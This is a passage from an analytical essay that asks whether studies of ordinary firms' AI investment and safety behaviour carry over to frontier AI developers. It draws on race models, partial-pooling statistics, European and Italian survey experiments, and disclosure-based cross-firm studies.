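With $\tau=0.2$, the weight is $0.04/(0.04+0.36)$, or 0.1, and the estimate is $0.1\times(-1.0)+0.9\times0.2=+0.08$. With $\tau=2$, the weight is about 0.92 and the estimate is −0.90. The same evidence about the same developer therefore suggests that pressure makes it slightly more careful if $\tau=0.2$ and much less careful if $\tau=2$. The estimate changes sign when $\tau$ is about 0.27.

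If the effects follow a bell curve and the developer is a random draw from it, this estimate has the smallest average squared error. It would then be a mistake to ignore the results from thousands of firms and rely only on a few observations of one developer. With no direct evidence about the developer, $s$ is infinite, $w$ is zero, and the best estimate is the population mean.

But people ask about frontier developers because they are unusual, not because they were picked at random. A sample without them can only show how much ordinary firms differ from one another. Huang makes a similar point about overlap: the variation in effects within a sample is at best a lower bound for the variation in the target population. In the invented example of 995 ordinary firms and five developers, every ordinary firm has an effect of exactly 0.2. A researcher who studied only those firms would estimate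 $\tau$ as zero and then give no weight to direct evidence about a developer.

Adding the five developers to the sample does not help much. The standard deviation across all 1,000 firms is still only about 0.085, and a developer whose own evidence is −1.0 would get an estimate of +0.17. A better model would give frontier developers their own mean, but that mean would have to be estimated from only five companies.

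Someone who uses partial pooling to defend average-firm evidence is therefore assuming that $\tau$ is small enough to cover frontier developers, and has to justify that assumption using what is known about the companies. The assumption matters less when the direct evidence is better. If the standard error of the developer's own figure were 0.2 instead of 0.6, the estimate would be −0.40 with $\tau=0.2$ and −0.99 with $\tau=2$, so people who disagreed about $\tau$ would at least agree on the sign.

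## Why might frontier developers respond differently, and why might they not?

People usually suggest six factors that might make frontier developers respond differently from ordinary firms. Frontier developers have few rivals and watch them closely. They compete for a very large prize, and they build models instead of buying them. Some have unusual owners and stated missions, some laws apply only to them, and the worst harm from their products would fall on people who aren't their customers. All six are plausible, but each also describes some companies outside AI.

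### Few rivals who watch one another

A frontier developer that delays a release has to consider how the few other frontier developers will react, whereas a café owner who cleans the kitchen less often can assume that cafés in the next city won't notice.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of other American developers soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses when companies that care only about profit would slow down without being forced to. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to advance their capabilities, from zero to one, while safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$ between those limits. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently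 end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows with its own capabilities at a rate $\alpha$ and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate $\beta$. A firm *races* if it develops at full speed and *paces* if it stays level with safety research.

When both firms race, their profits grow faster than under pacing by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, so racing together is worthwhile only if the *effective hazard*, a single rate that sums up how dangerous it is to race, is smaller than that. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the rival's progress hurts the firm either way, so slowing down reduces the firm's profit growth by the full $(1-g)\alpha$. The outcome depends on where the effective hazard lies relative to these two numbers.

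| Effective hazard | With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=0.5$ | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Above 1 | Only pacing |

Very low risk therefore sustains a race, and high risk rules out a permanent one, although a leader already far ahead of safety research may keep racing. In the middle row, the same two firms, with the same owners and technology, may race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do. If frontier developers are in that position, competition has no single effect on them that a survey of ordinary firms could predict.

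Developers can also observe a rival's released models but not the ones it keeps in-house, so they see less of each other than the basic model assumes. Fudenberg and Koh show this makes pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. They suggest outside evaluators such as METR, which assess models inside the companies, could help.

But aircraft makers and supermarket chains also have few rivals and watch each other. Fudenberg and Koh themselves build on older models of patent races. This moderator distinguishes frontier developers from the builders in the European survey, but not from every ordinary firm.

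### A large prize for being first

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. As more firms join, each shifts effort from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

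When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for the winner. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner if it is safe, but has a 40% chance of causing a disaster worth −20 to every firm. The winner expects $0.6\times10-0.4\times20$, or −2, while a firm that stays out expects −8 if another firm builds AGI. Each firm would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let another firm do so.

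The effect of money also depends on the critical number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. If a cross-firm study found that richer companies are more careful, the opposite might therefore be true at a frontier with many firms.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it first. A firm that releases first keeps more than half the market if the other follows. In an invented example where tests always detect an unsafe product, each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A monopolist would earn 1 in each of two periods from a safe product and pay 4.5 in liability for an unsafe one. Releasing without a test would earn it 0.1 less on average than testing in the first period, so the two firms together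 would do best to wait.

However, a firm that goes first gains a larger share of the later market if both products turn out to be safe. If the correlation between the two products' safety is 0.5, there is a 72% chance that both are safe, so the expected gain is 0.72 times the extra market share.

| First firm's later market share | Gain from going first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.036 | Both wait |
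| 60% | 0.072 | Both wait, or both release early |
| 70% | 0.144 | Both release early |

With a share of 60%, the gain doesn't cover the loss of 0.1, so neither firm would release early alone. But if both release early, they split the market and the loss, and each firm's gain of 0.072 is more than its 0.05 share of the loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Such a race becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike.

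They also find the opposite problem, which is too little entry from the firms' point of view. If tests are imprecise and the products are very similar, a firm can learn more by letting its rival release first and seeing what happens. Both may then wait, or only one may release, even though their joint profits would be highest if both released early. This may be better for the rest of society, because when a disaster would do great harm, it is usually best that neither firm releases early.

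The size of the prize for leading in AI is disputed. Choi and colleagues suggest it could be large because users' data improve a model, users face switching costs, and AI can help to build the next AI. An article in Lawfare objects that knowledge about AI leaks quickly to rivals and that AI products have few of the network effects that keep a leader ahead. OpenAI released ChatGPT first, but Anthropic has reportedly overtaken it in revenue, which fits the objection. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good for a developer even on selfish grounds. But developers may race for a prize that doesn't exist, so predicting their behaviour requires knowing what they believe about the prize.

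### When one developer's choice changes another's

A cross-firm study compares firms under some pressure with firms that escaped it, to estimate what the first group would have done without the pressure. This doesn't work if the firms under pressure also change how the other firms behave, which statisticians call *interference*.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has an example with three developers that each put 50% of their compute into capability research. One of them commits to almost none (0.06%), and the other two respond by cutting theirs to 35%. Someone who then compared the restrained developer with its rivals would find a gap of 35 percentage points, although the commitment had lowered its own share by 50. In general,

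$$\text{observed gap}=\text{effect on the developer}-\text{effect on its rivals},$$

which here is $-50-(-15)=-35$. If the rivals had sped up to 60% instead, the gap would have been 60 points, and the comparison would have exaggerated the effect.

Even the correct figure of 50 points would not show what happens when a rule binds everyone. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when all three developers race, 57% when one holds back, and 6% when all three adopt the same low share. These percentages are illustrative, not estimates. Several of the inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

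Interference is probably a minor problem in the European survey, because one builder's plans hardly affect 3,315 other firms spread over twelve countries. Frontier developers can only be compared with their competitors, so interference is probably a bigger problem there.

The models don't agree on what competitors would do.

| Model | Rivals' response when one developer holds back |
|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | They slow down too, if the commitment is credible |
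| Fudenberg and Koh | At intermediate risk, they may hold back or keep racing |
| Gan | They slow down part of the way in the main example, but may speed up if the prize is smaller |
| Choi and colleagues | They are less likely to release early if tests are informative, and may be more likely to if tests are poor |

None of the four papers tests its model against what developers have done. All four assume that companies calculate correctly and, for the most part, are alike. They also cover safety work less than one might expect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and in Gan's main example every developer devotes a fixed 5% of its compute to it. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent any further harm, which is doubtful for a stolen model.

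Gan's model also can't show that the prize drives developers to race. Without the prize, developers in the example would put only 0.33% of their compute into capability research, but Gan chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the model would produce the 50% share.

### Building models instead of buying them

A shop that uses a chatbot has no capability research to slow down, whereas a developer must divide its compute between making models stronger, making them safer and serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, which show that at least 73% of compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers. This figure indicates how much compute the company could move between capability and safety research, although it doesn't separate the two.

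Many other companies, including drug companies and car makers, also build dangerous products under pressure. Choi and colleagues say their model applies to self-driving cars as well. The danger and pressure frontier developers face are therefore a good reason to doubt that surveys of AI users generalise to them, but a weaker reason to doubt that studies of pharmaceutical research do.

Evidence from other industries suggests that a company's distance from the technological frontier can change how it responds to competition. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared patents with profit margins among British listed companies between 1973 and 1994. They found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They explain that competition leads firms that are level with their rivals to innovate to escape it, but discourages firms that have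 fallen behind, because they expect too little profit from catching up to justify the effort.

Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2009), in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, studied how existing firms in Britain responded when foreign companies set up new operations there. Existing firms innovated more and became more productive in industries close to the technological frontier, but foreign entry tended to discourage innovation in industries far behind it. An average across all the industries would have hidden this difference.

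This is evidence that the same pressure can have opposite effects on leaders and laggards, which none of the AI models provides. But the outcome measured was innovation, and an AI developer that innovates more under pressure might produce a better safety test or a more dangerous model. A British industry also counted as "close to the frontier" if it was nearly as productive as its American counterpart, which is true of plenty of ordinary manufacturers. The pattern may not be universal, since Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data. Researchers discovered the difference between leaders and laggards by comparing many firms at various distances from the frontier, and AI has very few firms at the front.

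### Missions and special rules

A company that cares about more than profit should be slower to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms in their model counted some of society's losses as their own. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might have that effect. Employees might too. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies that supports work on the tools needed to slow development.

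A mission can also be a reason to hurry. A company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may conclude that the world is safer if it develops advanced AI first, and several companies can believe this at once. Ownership and missions are therefore weak grounds for predicting even the direction in which frontier developers will differ from average firms.

Frontier developers may respond differently because they face special rules, such as California's law on frontier models, which has no equivalent for companies that merely use AI. A binding minimum for testing would keep developers from cutting testing below that level, however strong the competition, so their response would differ from that of unregulated firms. But banks and drug companies also face special rules, and researchers can study how those work.

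Developers may also offset a rule in unintended ways. In Gan's example, requiring all three developers to raise the safety share of their compute from 5% to 25% leads them to raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the extra compute from their customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited capability research. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, so in the model it lowers the risk somewhat but doesn't slow the race.

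### Harm to outsiders

If a chatbot keeps giving bad advice, its users can leave. The victims of an engineered disease may never have bought anything from the developer whose model helped to make it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces help to discipline companies over product accidents but do much less to prevent catastrophic harm to outsiders. (Trout works for an AI insurance company and recommends a form of compulsory insurance.)

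Courts can fill part of the gap by making a developer pay. Choi and colleagues calculate how much a single company should pay for its incentives to match society's. If a disaster does harm $D$, and a safe product gives customers a benefit of $C$ for every unit of profit, the right liability is

$$L=\frac{D}{1+C}.$$

A developer should pay for less than the full harm because it doesn't receive the full benefit either. If customers gain four times as much as the developer, it should pay a fifth. Its share of a disaster that costs $10 trillion would be $2 trillion, roughly investors' valuation of Anthropic in October. The company couldn't pay its share of a larger disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it no reason to take more care to prevent the additional harm. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*.

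Small chemical firms can also be judgment-proof, and they too harm people who never bought from them. Frontier developers may have more reason to be careful than a polluter does, because a big enough disaster would ruin them too. The race models rely on this. Trout adds that an accident at one developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did. But each developer gets only part of the benefit when its caution protects a shared reputation, so this is a weaker incentive than protecting its own.

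### Reasons to expect similar behaviour

Trout lists factors that distort safety decisions in any industry, such as competition, managers' short-term incentives and the prospect of a government bailout, and then looks for them among frontier developers. Many are present, as one would expect if developers are like other companies.

Frontier developers might respond like other companies because they raise money in the same markets and answer to the same courts, and their managers can gain from a high share price and lose their jobs after a bad year. Their engineers could also work for other technology companies, and some used to, but shared staff are a less convincing argument than shared investors. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which is a reason to expect those two companies to resemble each other, but not to expect either to resemble a construction company.

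Similar motives also don't guarantee similar responses. The firms in the race models are ordinary, selfish companies, with no special mission or founder. Yet in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same firm races when the danger is low and holds back when it is high. So someone can accept that OpenAI wants what every company wants and still doubt that it will respond to a rival as a supermarket would. A result carries over only if it comes from firms in a similar position, with close rivals, a reward for speed and the possibility of a disaster that would hurt them all. This suggests that the best evidence will come from concentrated, research-heavy industries with dangerous products, though even there a disaster rarely threatens every competitor at once.

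### Ordinary firms as customers

Even if ordinary firms are poor stand-ins for frontier developers, many are customers of those developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes how customers' concerns could influence a developer. In its setup, one company provides a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so agencies are willing to pay more for a safer model. The provider pays for safety training first, then recovers part of what the training is worth to the agencies when it bargains with each of them over the fee.

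Agencies can also do their own safety training, and competition generally leads them to do more of it than would maximise the industry's profits. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from the others. With five agencies offering moderately similar services, and typical values for the model's other parameters, each aims for about 50% more safety data than would be best for the industry. The desire to take a rival's business makes developers hurry in the race models, but it makes these agencies more careful because they bear the cost of an accident themselves.

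The provider may still do too little training, because the training benefits every agency but bargaining leaves the provider with only part of the gain. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately and have no way to do so. Tougher competition can also reduce total safety investment, because agencies with thin profits have less to spend on it.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a rule for customers can also change what the developer does. Suppose that each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the developer and its customer share equally, and that adding $x$ units costs either company $x^2$. Without a rule, each adds half a unit, so the product's safety is 1. If a regulator then requires the customer to ensure that the product's safety is at least 0.9, the developer can add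 nothing and the customer will do just enough to comply. This raises the developer's profit from 0.75 to 0.9 and lowers the product's safety from 1 to 0.9. Suitable standards for both companies avoid the problem. In Tsoy's model, which treats costs and competition differently, a minimum standard for customers does not backfire, so whether such a rule backfires depends on details that nobody has measured.

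Surveys of ordinary firms are the right evidence for this channel, because researchers could use them to find out whether businesses choose an AI model for its safety, what they would pay for a safer one, and whether they switch after an accident. But Tsoy's model has only one provider, so customers can't switch to a rival, and it deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. A hospital has good reason to pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong doses, but much less reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would hurt it no more than anybody else.

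## What have experiments on ordinary firms found about rivals and AI investment?

If firms invest more in AI when they expect their rivals to, they may be copying those rivals, or they may all have noticed the same useful software. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing what a random half of the firms believe about their rivals. Two recent experiments did this, one in twelve EU countries and one in Italy. Firms followed their rivals to some extent in both, but only one of the experiments provides evidence about AI.

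### What European firms did with news about their peers

Baumann and colleagues added their experiment to a regular, mostly telephone survey of senior executives run by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. Of the 5,067 firms that took part in the last quarter of 2025, about a third skipped at least one key question, leaving 3,316 that answered them all.

Each executive first guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, both at home and in Germany, France and Italy. The interviewer read out the actual figures to half of the executives. All of them then predicted how many similar firms would invest in AI over the next twelve months, and what share of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

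Firms counted as "similar" if they were in the same broad sector and size class (under 50 employees, or 50 and over). The actual figures came from an earlier round of the survey, and some were very rough. For example, the 0% figure for larger Greek construction firms was based on three answers. If a frontier developer's German office had taken part, it would probably have counted as a service company with 50 or more employees. The interviewer would have told it that 47% of similar firms had invested in AI, which would not have helped it keep track of a specific rival such as OpenAI.

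Most executives had guessed too low, by an average of 14 percentage points for domestic peers and 7 for foreign ones. Learning the actual figures changed both their predictions and their plans.

| Average answer | Firms not told | Firms told | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic peers expected to invest in AI | 23.6% | 27.9% | 4.3 |
| Foreign peers expected to invest in AI | 28.2% | 31.5% | 3.3 |
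| AI's share of the firm's own planned investment | 8.33% | 10.13% | 1.8 |

Dividing 1.8 by 4.3 gives a response of 0.42 points for each extra point of expected domestic investment. But the news also changed beliefs about foreign firms, so Baumann and colleagues used *two-stage least squares* to separate the two. The first stage estimates how much the news changed each firm's beliefs, given how wrong its guesses had been. The second stage relates the firm's plans only to that part of its beliefs. This gives an effect of 0.570 for domestic peers and −0.224 for foreign peers, which together roughly reproduce the total:

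$$0.570\times4.3-0.224\times3.3\approx1.7.$$

The foreign effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If foreign peers have no effect, the domestic effect is probably closer to 0.42 than to 0.57. Both values are well inside the 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.90.

American developers may still respond to Chinese ones despite this result. The foreign peers in this experiment were firms in the three largest EU economies. A Portuguese builder seldom competes with a German one, whereas frontier developers sell their models worldwide. For firms in Germany, France and Italy, the "foreign" figure also included their own country.

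The experiment also measured the share of investment that firms planned to devote to AI, rather than the amount. A firm that cuts its total investment from €100,000 to €80,000 but keeps its AI budget at €8,000 raises its AI share from 8% to 10%. Baumann and colleagues defined AI broadly enough in their questionnaire to include chatbots and text mining, and none of their questions about AI covered how firms test it for dangers.

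### Trimming bad guesses

The result doesn't depend on a few extreme misperceptions (a misperception is the gap between the actual figure and the executive's guess). When Baumann and colleagues dropped the top and bottom 0.5% of misperceptions about domestic and foreign peers, which removed 49 firms, the estimate fell from 0.570 to 0.522.

This check did not target large firms, and the sample does contain some. Among the firms that were not told the figures, the average number of employees was 126 and the standard deviation was 1,838. If the largest firm has $M$ employees, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ must satisfy

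$$\sigma^2\le\mu\,(M-\mu),$$

so $M$ is at least 26,800. A company of that size stays in the trimmed sample as long as its executive made a reasonable guess about its peers. But it is still only one firm among 3,267.

### Do larger firms respond less?

Firms might follow their peers because they fear falling behind, or because they infer from their peers' investment that AI is worth buying. Baumann and colleagues reasoned that if fear of falling behind matters, the response should be stronger where competition is stronger, which they expected among smaller firms and in less concentrated markets. The estimates fit this prediction, but half of them are unreliable.

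| Group | Effect of domestic peers | F-statistic | Effect of the news on plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales up to €2 million | 0.835 | 2.2 | 0.178 |
| Sales above €2 million | 0.430 | 15.8 | 0.125 |
| Fewer employees than the median | 0.748 | 3.2 | 0.170 |
| More employees than the median | 0.385 | 20.4 | 0.121 |
| Less concentrated market | 0.803 | 2.6 | 0.144 |
| More concentrated market | 0.418 | 14.5 | 0.135 |

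The F-statistic measures how clearly the news changed firms' beliefs. Economists call an instrument *weak* when this statistic is below about 10. Two-stage least squares in effect divides the change in plans by the change in beliefs, so if the change in beliefs might be close to zero, the estimate can be far too large or too small. All three high estimates rely on weak instruments, and Baumann and colleagues advise caution about the ones for low sales and low concentration. Even if the standard errors were reliable, the gap of 0.4 between firms with low and high sales would have a standard error of about 0.44, so it could easily be due to chance.

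The last column skips the division and gives the rise in a firm's planned AI share for each point by which the firm had underestimated its domestic peers. On this measure, the news changed plans about equally in less and more concentrated markets. The main estimates differ largely because firms in less concentrated markets seem to have changed their beliefs about domestic peers less.

Even if the pattern were solid, applying it to frontier developers would be extrapolation, because "larger" here means any firm with sales above €2 million a year. The split also relies on treating large size and a concentrated market as signs of weak competitive pressure. That may be sensible for builders and shops, but it doesn't fit frontier developers, which are very large and have few rivals yet describe the pressure on them as intense.

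Access to money might be a more useful way to divide firms. *Innovation Across Borders* (Baumann, 2026), the study's registration, included a plan to compare firms by access to credit, because a firm that learns it is behind may be unable to afford to catch up. That comparison is not among those published. A developer that can raise tens of billions of dollars might respond much more strongly than a builder that relies on an overdraft. But Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports that euro-area firms in digital sectors perceived AI adoption more accurately, so news about adoption would probably surprise a developer less.

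### Robots but not AI in Italy

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 20 employees. The roughly 3,080 firms that answered the key questions had 96 employees on average, and more than half had fewer than 50. The researchers told half the firms what share of firms in their sector and size class used AI or robots, or planned to by the end of 2024. Firms had underestimated this share by 25 percentage points on average. The information raised the share of competitors they expected to use these technologies by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%.

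| Technology | Firms not told that planned to use it by 2027 | Change among firms told (points) | Effect of one more point of expected competitor adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 38% | +6.7 | 0.704 |
| Predictive AI | 48% | +2.1 | 0.020 |
| Generative AI | 52% | −0.2 | 0.066 |

Only the effect on robotics is statistically significant. The simple comparison has a p-value of 0.029, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers tested three technologies. The more convincing evidence is that the news raised robotics plans most among firms that had most underestimated their competitors.

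The AI results don't show that firms ignore their rivals, because the 90% confidence intervals include increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be weaker because many firms already planned to use AI, and because most of those using it were still experimenting. The wording may also have mattered, since firms were given one figure for AI and robotics combined. An engineering company told that 59% of its peers used "advanced technologies" may have thought mainly of robots.

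The two experiments also measured different outcomes. Cullen and colleagues asked whether a firm would use AI at all, while Baumann and colleagues asked how much of its investment would go to AI. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether firms planned any AI investment, the estimate was 0.544 with a standard error of 0.392, which isn't significant either. Rivals may influence how much firms invest in AI more than whether they invest, but neither experiment is precise enough to settle this.

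Among the Italian firms that received no news, those that expected more competitors to adopt advanced technologies were more likely to plan to use robots and both kinds of AI. Without the randomised experiment, researchers comparing firms could have interpreted this correlation as imitation in AI, which the experiment did not confirm.

A flaw in the survey let most respondents change their first guess after reading the correct figure, and some evidently did. The researchers therefore replaced the guesses with predictions from each firm's characteristics, which explain only about 28% of the variation. This affects the estimate of 0.704, but not the simple comparison between firms that were told the correct figure and firms that were not.

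Cullen and colleagues report no trimmed estimate. They winsorised the guesses at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but only to build those predictions. The survey weights probably reduce the influence of large firms much more. About two-thirds of the firms that supplied the adoption figures in 2024 had 50 or more employees, but after weighting, most firms in the 2025 experiment had fewer than 50. The weights are right for describing Italian firms in general, but they make the result less informative about the largest firms.

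The paper doesn't compare firms by number of employees. The closest comparison is by market share, and only for robotics. The effect was 0.929 among firms with a below-median share of their sector and 0.358 among the rest, which resembles the European pattern for size. The effect was 0.734 in more concentrated markets and 0.567 in less concentrated ones, the opposite of the European pattern. None of these differences is statistically significant. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?* singles out small firms and firms with high mark-ups as responding strongly, but the data can't establish that they respond more than other firms.

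### From copying rivals to cutting safety

Together, the experiments show that some ordinary firms plan to invest more in a technology when they learn that their peers are further ahead than they thought. Concluding from this that frontier developers will cut safety requires several more steps.

Firms may not act on their plans. The Italian study's registration, *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025), includes a plan to check actual adoption about a year later. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff (2025) has already followed German firms for about a year after telling some of them about AI's productivity gains and its adoption in their industry. Adoption was more likely a year later in firms where the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, which suggests that such news can affect behaviour as well as survey answers. Menkhoff also found that firms already using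 AI cut their prices when they learned about competitors' adoption, so firms can respond to rivals in ways other than copying them.

A builder may buy AI software because its competitors' purchases suggest that the software works, or because it fears falling behind them. Frontier developers don't need their rivals to convince them that AI is worth investing in. Only the fear of falling behind resembles the pressure in models of an AI race, and neither experiment can measure how much of the response comes from that fear.

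The largest gap is that these experiments measure investment rather than safety, and a developer that matches a rival's spending may test its models more or less than before. Developers could even become safer if they copied one another's precautions as well as spending. To find out, researchers would have to tell a random half of companies how carefully their rivals test, then measure whether those companies change their own testing. They could do this with hundreds of ordinary manufacturers, but half of five frontier developers is two or three companies, too few for a reliable comparison.

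## What have cross-firm studies found about safety?

The experiments in Europe and Italy measured plans to invest, so evidence about safety has to come from observational studies that compare firms. Those about AI usually measure something a company wrote, such as a warning in its annual report, while those about airlines, factories and nuclear plants often measure accidents.

### Attention to risk in annual reports

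Companies listed in the United States must describe their main risks in annual filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. In *Data as liability*, Kansoy and Huo (2026) analysed about 84,000 firm-years of these filings from 1994 to 2023 (a firm-year is one firm in one year). They measured how much attention each firm gave to the risk of data breaches, and separated firms that invent AI from firms that adopt it. Adoption was associated with about 5% more attention than the sample average. When they included both activities in the same regression, invention was associated with almost no difference in attention.

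Kansoy and Huo found the most attention to breaches among adopters whose AI deals directly with customers, as a public chatbot does. Frontier developers deploy AI as well as invent it, so the study is weak evidence that they worry less about security than their customers do. They also have little influence on the estimate, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, and Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta can have supplied only about 30 of the 84,000 firm-years.

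The outcome is what companies disclose rather than how they behave, though some evidence links the warnings to real danger. *Disaggregating AI Disclosures* (Jun, 2026) compared what US-listed companies wrote about AI with whether they later suffered a data breach. Of seven uses of AI, an emphasis on customer engagement was most strongly associated with later breaches. So companies seem to write most about breaches roughly where breaches are most likely.

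Some AI-intensive firms may also respond differently from the average firm. *Data Risk, Firm Growth and Innovation*, which covers all US-listed firms from 2000 to 2022, found that a higher risk of losing data slows growth and lowers productivity at the average firm. But a select group of AI-intensive firms, although highly exposed to this risk, developed ways to protect their data that also made them more productive in other areas, and they became more innovative and profitable. These firms are the closest in the sample to frontier developers, and the effect on them was the opposite of the average.

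A much smaller study looks for such a change of direction. *When AI Disclosure Intensifies* (2026) follows 53 large US firms from 2020 to 2024. It counts the AI terms in each annual filing, $A$, and compares them with the number of phrases that indicate governance problems, such as "material weakness" or "restatement". Apart from control variables, the fitted curve is

$$\ln(1+\text{risk phrases})=0.0148\,A-0.00006\,A^2.$$

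The number of risk phrases increases with the number of AI terms up to about 123 terms and then decreases. At the peak, one plus the number of risk phrases is about 2.5 times as high as for a firm that doesn't mention AI. At 234 terms, the highest count in the sample, it is about 1.2 times as high.

The downward part of the curve relies on about 20 of the 265 firm-years. The peak hardly moves when the study winsorises the AI counts at the 99th percentile, which caps about three observations, or when it drops Nvidia, the firm with the most AI terms. However, a quadratic curve always turns somewhere, so it can turn down even if the true relationship only levels off. Most of the firms came from a list based on the NASDAQ-100, an index that includes Alphabet and Meta, so the sample may include the parents of two frontier labs. But the risk phrases are about accounting controls and investigations,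 and a developer whose accounts are in excellent order can still build dangerous models.

### Competition and exaggeration

Competition may also change how honestly companies describe their AI. *Caught up in the AI rat race* (Ju, 2025) examines whether listed firms in the United States overstate their AI investment when their rivals are technologically strong ("AI washing") or understate it to protect their secrets ("AI hushing"). Ju ranked each firm among its peers from one to ten, once by how much it wrote or said about its AI investment and once by its share of staff with AI skills. A firm's score is the first rank minus the second, and a positive score indicates washing.

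Pressure on a firm is its rivals' accumulated research spending, weighted by how closely they compete with it, divided by the firm's own accumulated research spending. When pressure was one standard deviation higher, the score was 0.78 ranks higher, or about 15% of a standard deviation. The effect remained when Ju used only changes in pressure that came from tax credits for rivals' research in other states. This test provides better evidence of causation than a simple comparison of firms.

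Ranks limit the influence of extreme firms, but they also prevent firms with the most AI staff from getting a positive score. A company in the top tenth for AI staff has a rank of ten, and its rank for talk can't be higher than ten. Ju reports a stronger effect both among firms that lead in AI investment and among those that lag. For a company in the top tenth, however, a higher score can only mean that its talk has caught up with its investment. The measure of pressure has a similar weakness, because Google's research budget is so large that its rivals' spending looks small beside it.

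Competition could still encourage frontier developers to exaggerate, since they need investors and customers to believe in their models. But a later version of *Caught up in the AI rat race* reports that this effect disappears at firms with strong reasons to protect commercial secrets, and frontier developers have many secrets to protect.

Chinese evidence suggests that a shortage of money widens the gap between what firms say about AI and what they do. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) scored the AI claims in listed firms' reports and investor slides between 2018 and mid-2025, and compared the scores with an index of real investment based on patents, AI assets and the pay of technical staff. Claims did not predict later investment, and the gap was wider among firms that had trouble raising finance. Safety researchers therefore have reason to be careful with a company's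 claims about AI when it is trying to raise money, though this study, like Ju's, is about exaggerated claims of investment, not of safety.

### Policies, patents and interviews

The AI Company Data Initiative has the largest collection of information on corporate AI governance, drawn from the public disclosures of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) reports that 40% of these companies say their board or a committee oversees AI. Only 12.4% report a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 13% say they follow a formal governance framework. Many companies therefore disclose who is responsible for AI but not what those people do.

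These figures are simple percentages, so they involve no effect estimates or outlier trimming. They don't distinguish a company with a good but unpublished policy from one with no policy. Adding or removing five frontier developers would change each percentage by less than 0.2 points, so the figures describe AI governance in general and provide almost no evidence about the frontier.

A study of Chinese firms comes closer to the subject of safety, but its sample is very selective. *AI Safety Governance and Corporate Innovation Speed* (Chen, 2026) uses patents, annual reports and social responsibility reports from firms listed in mainland China between 2019 and 2024. It measures innovation speed by the time between "spikes", or years of unusually heavy research spending. The dataset excludes firms with fewer than two spikes, financial firms and firms with missing data, which leaves 1,903 firm-years.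 Chen also winsorised all continuous variables at 1%.

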